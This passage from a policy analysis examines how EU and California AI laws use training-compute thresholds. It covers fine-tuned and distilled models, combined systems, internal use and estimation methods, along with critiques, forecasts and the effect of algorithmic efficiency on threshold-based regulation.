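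Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, so a company that adds 6 × 10^24 has no new duties, while one that adds 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a provider. Because the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

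The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore cover minor changes to large models but miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission also deliberately set the fraction high. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

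Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took, because its developer has kept the figure secret. If they can't estimate it either, their limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations, a company that knows this can add almost 3 × 10^24 without becoming a provider and taking on a provider's legal duties, while one that doesn't must stay below 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much.

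California has no such fraction. Under the definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces, the 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, which matters when one company trains a model and another modifies it.

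| Original model | Second company adds | Second company's position in the EU | Second company's position in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 (20%) | Not a provider | Not a frontier developer |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 (40%) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Not a frontier developer |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 (22%) | Not a provider | Total passes 10^26, but the company's own share does not |
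| 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 (20%) | Not a provider | Frontier developer |

In the third case, training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, yet on the natural reading of the statute neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's rule has a similar gap at a lower compute threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the first company's model is below it, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. Neither has to notify the Commission, unless the change is found to be significant despite being below the one-third mark.

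The one-third compute threshold is also a poor guide to danger. A modifier could train a model on a small collection of virology data and change the ability regulators care about most, while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. But the provider may not be able to foresee the effect of every smaller modification either, especially once the model's weights are public.

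When the European Commission wrote the rule in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes such modifications as exceptional. Eight months later, Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, appears to have exceeded the threshold by a wide margin. Its model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pre-training focused on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor did the rest.

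If these shares refer to computation, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, which is nine times what the rule requires. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, nearly six times the original model's share. Composer 2 would also pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Outsiders had to discover Composer 2's origin themselves, and Moonshot confirmed it in response to published reports, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. A regulator who relies on the fraction needs to know which model a product started from, and companies do not always volunteer this.

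### Whether a student inherits its teacher's class

New York's law covered distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's answers, until legislators amended it in March 2026.

Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Another company uses it to generate a private set of answers, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and then trains a student model on them with 5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company must count the computation used to generate the answers, including any it discarded, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold. If the answers had already been public, the total would be only 5 × 10^24.

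The argument for inheritance is that the student may be able to do much of what made the teacher worth regulating. If the teacher's developer has to guard against its use in making weapons while an unguarded student gives the same help, the safeguards on the teacher achieve little. An exemption for students would also give developers a reason to offer a student instead of the teacher. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to make a model that keeps much of the original's capability, such as quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and pruning (removing some of them).

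On the other hand, a student model learns only from the answers it sees. If a company distils a leading model's replies to customers about late parcels, it gets a model that is good at answering those questions, and treating that model as a frontier model would be over-inclusive. It is also hard to trace which models have learned from a frontier model. People post AI output all over the web, and the Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count partly because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public data. If every model that had learned from a frontier model's output inherited its class, almost any new model trained on web pages would qualify.

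In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest treating two kinds of rule differently. Where a duty would only produce duplicate paperwork for similar models, one model's paperwork can serve for all of them. A rule meant to prevent a particular use or risk may have to cover derivatives and distillations to keep working. This seems right, and it could work as a presumption. A student made directly from a regulated teacher would inherit the safeguards until its developer produced test results showing that it lacked the dangerous abilities. The parcel company could probably produce those results cheaply.

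The Commission's position on a provider that distils its own model is unclear. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, and they treat a provider's later development as part of the same model. That suggests the student model has the same classification as the teacher. But the annex on counting compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a student with its own pre-training run could fall far below the compute threshold.

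### Several models in one system

The compute thresholds do not count the combined compute of models that work together. If a company builds an agent from five models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the total is 3 × 10^25, but each model remains below the EU's threshold. If the company merged the weights of just two of them into a single model, the guidelines would require it to add their compute, and the merged model, at 1.2 × 10^25, would exceed the threshold.

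Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. They also describe a developer with a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of unpublished data on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. The protein experiment combined models in a similar way, for a benign purpose. GPT-6.2 designed the small binding proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing, so the 10.9% success rate is a result of all the models together.

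Adding up the compute would not solve this, because the total is a poor measure of what the models can do together. A hundred copies of a weak translation model, for example, can still only translate. Regulators would also struggle to decide whom to regulate. A two-person firm can connect models from three large companies through paid access, and a law that treated the firm as the developer of a frontier system would make it assess the risks of models whose weights it cannot see. It would be more sensible for each developer to test its model with the tools and other models that people are likely to combine it with, although this would miss combinations that nobody anticipated.

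### A model that never leaves the company

The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which the Commission interprets to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained its own large model and used it to decide European customers' claims would therefore be covered, even if customers never interacted with the model.

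Other internal uses seem to fall outside the AI Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The developer sells nothing, and it is hard to name a person whose rights the trading affects. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could keep its strongest model for AI research, perhaps to design the next one, and argue that it has placed nothing on the market. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it externally. Thieves could copy the weights, for instance.

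California's definition applies whether or not a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that will pass the threshold, and the reports that large developers send to the state cover internal use. This is the better starting point for a regulator worried about theft or loss of control, because both can happen before release.

### Regulating companies instead

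Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from difficulties like these that the law should target companies. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

Part of their argument is that models change quickly. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which performed better by reasoning before it answered, and a smaller model, o1-mini. O1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly took too little computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the definition of training compute to get harder to apply as well. They ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a failed training run restarts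 from a saved copy, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. If states answer differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another. The list of companies with a billion dollars to spend changes more slowly, and a legislator without technical training can follow it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, and a foreign government could steal it to build its own powerful models. The company might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for detecting sabotage. American law already distinguishes between products and firms. Regulators approve drugs individually, because a pill already made does not usually become riskier when its maker changes its procedures. They supervise many financial firms as a whole, because a failure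 inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers.

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but were writing for themselves, had taken the opposite view three months earlier, preferring compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones for now. They argue that foundation models present special challenges because of their own characteristics, while the companies behind them vary considerably. Compute can be measured, thresholds based on it are hard to evade, and it still tracks ability. Even when a model's performance depends on how long it reasons, a model with more training compute tends to do better for the same amount of reasoning. They recommend using compute as a first filter, then testing capabilities.

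Choosing which developers a law covers is separate from choosing what they must do, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute might use a property of models to identify companies and then regulate each company's conduct as a whole. Their arguments about stolen secrets and saboteurs are strong reasons for placing duties on the whole company, but they do not show that spending is the best way to choose the companies. Spending is also hard to define. The sample statute counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model whose reasoning or adaptability is comparable to typical human cognition. A large technology firm would have to decide which of its projects have that aim, and its accountants would have as much room for argument as engineers have when they count operations.

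California already combines a model test with a company test, but its company test uses last year's revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company's spending on AI. The two measures can give opposite answers, as in this table of invented companies.

| Company | California's basic duties | California's strictest duties | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion on AI and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
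| Small laboratory with $40 million in revenue that spends $300 million, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Established firm with $5 billion in revenue that spends $3 billion on AI but has no model above 6 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $20 million on a model with 10^24 operations | No | No | No |

The start-up example shows why spending is a better measure than revenue for a fast-moving industry. Investors can pay for a very large training run long before customers pay for anything, and California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. If the start-up began selling in January 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not count as a large developer until 2028.

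The small laboratory escapes the strictest duties under either test, yet it may be the most worrying of the four, because anyone can download its weights and it cannot take them back. Its revenue has no effect on what a downloader can do with the model. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that legislators might exempt small firms and open-source developers, among others, because the benefits of today's open models outweigh their drawbacks. But they want any exemption for open models to be revisable, so that a state could impose a narrow restriction once someone showed that such models materially increased a particular risk and that milder measures would not be enough. California's revenue test works as a fixed exemption for both open and closed models. In the EU, revenue does not matter for this purpose, so the same laboratory would have the full duties for a model with systemic risk as soon as it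 put the weights online for European users, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception.

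## Training compute as the dividing line

Whether an AI laboratory has duties in Europe or California depends on the number of operations used to train its model. The laboratory has to estimate this number, and a regulator or journalist checking the estimate usually has less information. When a model is close to a threshold, the choice of estimation method can decide whether the law applies.

### Estimating the number

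The usual estimate of training compute is based on how many parameters a model has (the weights that training adjusts) and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

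A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. The formula ignores some operations, such as the extra ones needed for very long passages, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

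A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both were possible. They suggest that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the mean would be 1.01 × 10^25, and the model would be 1% over the EU's threshold.

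Outsiders can make much larger mistakes. Many large models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into parts, only a few of which process each token. The formula should count only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under both lines. An outsider who knew the advertised size but not the number of active parameters would get 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times too much, and put the model over both.

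Many developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI then estimates it from whatever information it can find, including benchmark scores, which it compares with those of models whose compute is known. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main clue was Anthropic's comment that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The resulting estimate ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers almost the entire gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

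### Deciding what counts

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU counts everything meant to improve the model before its release.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the study for the Commission, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that recounting after every fine-tuning would be impractical, and that fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The last argument has since weakened. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, report that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning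 model R1 was used for training after pre-training, and they recommend counting it.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model generates its own training material. It tries a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training favours the good ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If a developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 that learning takes, so counting generation makes the total more than four times as large.

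The imbalance was far greater in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from the move took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would count the search as training compute because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. Under their test, a computation counts if it updates the model's weights directly or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

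By the same test, they would leave out synthetic data (text written by another model) if other developers could use it. However, the AI Act's recital on compute includes synthetic data generation in the total. The Commission's guidelines take a middle position and count only privately generated data.

Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned runs. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a run that fails and 5 × 10^25 on one that works, the model counts as 5 × 10^25, half of California's threshold, although the developer has used 1.3 × 10^26 in total. Excluding the failed run is reasonable if the purpose is to guess what the finished model can do, since that run contributed nothing to its weights, but less so if the purpose is to find out which companies can train very large models.

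For some models, there is no obvious way to count training compute. A developer could take ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, and join them into one mixture of experts. The total is 10^26 operations, but the ten may have learned much the same things. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, though they admit that this rule would let a developer hide compute.

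A model's compute total also depends on which kinds of arithmetic are counted. California counts integer or floating-point operations, while the EU's text mentions only floating-point ones. Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a network, although they derived that figure from energy savings rather than a count of operations. With 0.16, the total for the 200-billion-parameter model above would be 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

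### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Compute tracks capability, and a threshold based on it avoids burdening small developers. Developers can measure it cheaply and know it before training, and outsiders can check it.

More training compute reliably lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text outside its training data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them in more ways and because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. In a simple linear model where each quantity depends only on the previous one, three correlations of 0.8 would leave a correlation of about 0.5 between compute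 and risk. The link between compute and capability has also been weakening.

Compute is easier to measure than capability, because it takes only a multiplication, while testing for dangerous abilities takes weeks of expert work. Heim and Koessler thought that the exact method hardly mattered while compute was growing fourfold every year. They were right about telling one generation of models from the next, but a company near the threshold needs more precision. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. The two methods usually differ by enough to move any of these six across the threshold.

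Developers also know a model's training compute early. They reserve chips months ahead, and Erben and colleagues think developers have settled the design, data and hardware by the last few weeks before the main run. Tests of a model's abilities can't give such early warning, because there is no model to test yet. For the same reason, a provider has very little evidence at this stage to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless. Early knowledge also depends on having a main run to plan. If a developer trains one model continuously for years, its total compute rises gradually, and it may be hard to say when the developer knew it would cross the threshold.

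The claim that outsiders can check compute is weaker, because Heim and Koessler were describing a possibility. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they could confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model or its data. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical way to verify them.

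Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, according to research that Ansari reviews, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large computing job, but not whether it is AI training or something else, such as a climate simulation. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough.

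The EU also faces legal obstacles. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own the data centres they train in, so there is no independent cloud company to ask. The Commission can demand documents and compare the two kinds of estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach, but a dishonest company would understate both. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model but reported 9 × 10^24, the reported figure would be too low by a factor of 2.2, which is no more than the average error when outsiders estimate compute from benchmark scores.

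Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to a government when it has a good chance of eventually being caught. This is plausible for outright lies, especially if the law protects employees who report them. But a company takes much less risk by choosing the most favourable reading of an unclear rule, so the argument is less reassuring in those cases.

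Whether a compute threshold spares small developers depends on the price of computation. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They called their price assumption optimistic, and they left out staff and experiments. At those prices, a threshold of 10^26 spared almost everyone, but a company with $40 million in revenue could have crossed a threshold of 10^25 by buying a run of 3 × 10^25 for about $21 million. A fixed threshold also protects fewer small developers over time, because the computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. If that continued, a run of 10^26 would cost $7 million by about 2031.

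### A filter before the real test

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to identify which models need attention, then use better evidence to decide what to do about them. The cruder a measure is, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold can fairly be required to notify the government, test the model and take some precautions. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and it should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

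Regulators already use this approach elsewhere. American environmental officials check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a screening level before they carry out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although the number of users does not show that a platform is harmful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, likewise calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It says lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the number at which it is set.

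Transformer makes a practical argument for using compute as a filter. If regulators abandoned compute and relied only on tests for dangerous abilities, somebody would have to run those tests on every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford this.

The EU's law fits the idea of a filter fairly well, because a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. California's definition doesn't allow this, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of its test results. This matters less than it might because California's basic duties are mostly about reporting, and Heim and Koessler think a crude measure can support duties of that kind.

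### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

Hooker argues that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because they are based on parameter counts, while the laws set thresholds in training operations. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters takes more compute than one with 176 billion if it trains on more than 22 times as much data. But Hooker also attributes the gains to cleaner data and better training methods, which do reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Transformer accepts that small models sometimes win, but replies that the leading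 language models have consistently been the ones that took the most compute. That was a fair description in 2024, but it is harder to check now that so many leading developers keep their compute figures secret.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and therefore doubts that any number is the right threshold. Heim and Koessler largely agree about the uncertainty, but they see it as a reason to test the largest models. A regulator can use 10^26 to choose which models to test as long as new dangers are more likely to appear above that line than below it, even without knowing that danger begins there.

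She was right that the laws left "FLOP" underspecified. When she wrote, no official guidance explained how to treat mixtures of experts or discarded data, and she warned that developers would exploit the gaps. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer using a given method can't cut its training compute without making the model less capable, whereas it could easily train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark. This answers the worry that developers will cut compute, but they could still reclassify it. The Commission's guidelines have since closed some of the gaps in Europe.

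Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Hooker pointed out that a model can become more capable, and riskier, by using more of it. *Beyond Training (2026)* finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares yet addresses inference, but still describes training compute as a useful way to screen models before release. Transformer suggested adding reinforcement learning or inference to the count, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, and admitted that the last option was "a bit of a fudge".

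Finally, Hooker objects that the thresholds direct scarce government experts towards imagined future models and away from harms that existing models already cause. Defenders mostly concede that compute thresholds do not help with racial bias or fake sexual images, and say that other laws should deal with them. Those laws would still leave open how a government with few technical staff should divide their time, which depends on how likely and how serious people think the future dangers are.

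Together, her objections are strong against using the compute line as a measure of danger, but much weaker against using it as a filter, provided that a second test actually follows.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Hooker notes that none of the policies justified its choice of threshold, and nobody has since produced evidence that models become dangerous at either one. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5 × 10^25, so both of these leading 2023 models exceeded the EU threshold. Neither reached the American threshold of 10^26, which was nearly five times GPT-4's total.

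The 2023 US executive order set a second threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so many more laboratories can build them, and there was little research on whether more compute made these tools more capable.

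Both general thresholds are round powers of ten, and their position relative to the leading models has changed. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above both. Heim and Koessler argue that such changes require the EU to update its threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities names no date, so they read "the most advanced" models as those leading at the time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

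Proposals for international agreements differ even more on the number. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)* compares eight proposals, only four of which name thresholds. Those four would ban models above a set level of training compute, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27. A ban can reasonably have a different threshold from a reporting duty because it serves a different purpose, but a thousandfold disagreement about the same kind of ban suggests that the evidence does little to constrain the choice.

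### How many models the lines will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. In 2025, two groups tried to forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) used Epoch AI's database of notable models to project how much compute new releases would use, then counted those above each threshold.

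*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds? (2025)*, by Epoch AI, bases its forecast on six inputs. Spending on the largest training run, the price of computing and the length of the run determine the size of the largest model each year. The other three (the number of notable models, the number close to the largest, and the historical spread of compute) determine how many models exceed a given threshold. The central forecast extends past trends, with the largest run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. A cautious version assumes that spending levels off, and an aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

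| | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 2 |
| CSIS's count | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI's forecast | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

CSIS's count is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one, but the number of models ever trained above a threshold cannot fall, so the two counts cannot both be complete. CSIS probably left out models with speculative estimates or none, and eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no estimate. The counts also differ on which models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. A year later CSIS, also using Epoch AI's estimates,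 counted GPT-4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.

The count of three models in May 2026 is far below a forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027, and also below the cautious forecast of 10. The forecast may have been too high, but the count is poor evidence of that. If the companies with the largest models also disclose the least about them, an outside count will miss the largest models most often. The forecasters were also very unsure. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges together ran from 25 to 2,007.

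Both forecasts also understate how many risk assessments a regulator would receive if a law treats each major update as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it as one model, but such a law could require an assessment for each.

### Tying the line to the largest run

A legislature could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule of this kind to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This number is steadier than under a fixed threshold because the threshold rises with the largest run. Compute for the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, so a fixed threshold that starts at the level of the largest run is about 21 times below it two years later, and many ordinary models have passed the threshold. The group within a factor of ten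 of the largest run grows only as more companies become able to keep up. Epoch AI found that this group had grown by about 11% a year since 2010.

Its mid-2025 list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, so the relative line would be 4.6 × 10^25. All 25 models with numerical estimates are at or over the EU's line, but only six would be over this one. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a relative line does roughly that.

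A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run makes a developer's status depend on its rivals. Suppose the largest run so far used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a company plans a run of 5 × 10^25. The company is covered, so it hires evaluators and prepares a risk assessment. Then a competitor finishes a run of 6 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 6 × 10^25, and the company's model becomes exempt before it has finished training, although nothing about the model has changed. Freezing each model's status on the day its training starts would solve this, but the company would still need to know the size of a competitor's largest run, which the competitor may consider secret.

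Competitors could also manipulate the line. A leading company could raise it by announcing an enormous training run, which would free smaller rivals from their duties, or keep those rivals covered by hiding the run. Erben and colleagues worry about such strategic disclosure. A regulator would need reliable figures from every leading company to know where the line was, so the lack of outside verification matters more than it does with a fixed threshold.

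Hooker proposes instead a threshold that covers a top percentage of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Using a percentile makes the rule less sensitive to one extraordinary training run, but someone has to decide which models to include in the ranking. Epoch AI's projections imply about 61 notable models with known compute in 2025 and 140 in 2030, so a top-tenth rule would cover about 6 models in 2025 and 14 in 2030. If the ranking also included the thousands of small models that hobbyists publish, the top tenth would include hundreds. Developers also could not be certain whether the rule covered their models until the year ended.

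A regulator could avoid most of these problems by publishing a schedule of fixed thresholds in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest announcing likely ranges based on the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. That compute grows four to five times a year, so the threshold would double roughly every six months. A developer could then look up the threshold for the month it planned to train, without knowing anything about its competitors. The schedule would be wrong whenever growth departed from the trend, and it would steadily exempt models as capable as those it used to cover.

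## When capability rises faster than training compute

A regulator who selects models by training compute assumes that more compute produces a more capable model. This assumption is most reliable when one developer trains two models with the same methods in the same year. It is less reliable for models trained several years apart, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and for models from different companies, because some companies are better at this than others.

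### Algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. People usually call this algorithmic efficiency, although much of the gain may come from data. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is 3. A model's "effective compute" is its training compute multiplied by this gain, or the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same capability.

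Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability after 10^26 operations of training, and the compute needed for that ability falls threefold every year. Another developer could reach the same ability with 3.3 × 10^25 operations one year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The last figure is below even the EU's threshold.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training that used data from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are much higher. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year under one way of averaging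 the trends and sixtyfold under another. For the following year, the institute's analyst expected about twentyfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute for the same ability after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of both newer ranges | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | The 2024 study | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
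| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^23 three years later, the level at which the European Commission begins to presume that a model is general-purpose. The faster rates may not last three years, since researchers measured them over short periods.

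The estimates vary so much because few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. Developers keep their compute secret, and models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that pair as a trend would imply that efficiency improves about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year. Some calculations also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given moment. Epoch AI's author made this assumption in an earlier paper but now calls it clearly false.

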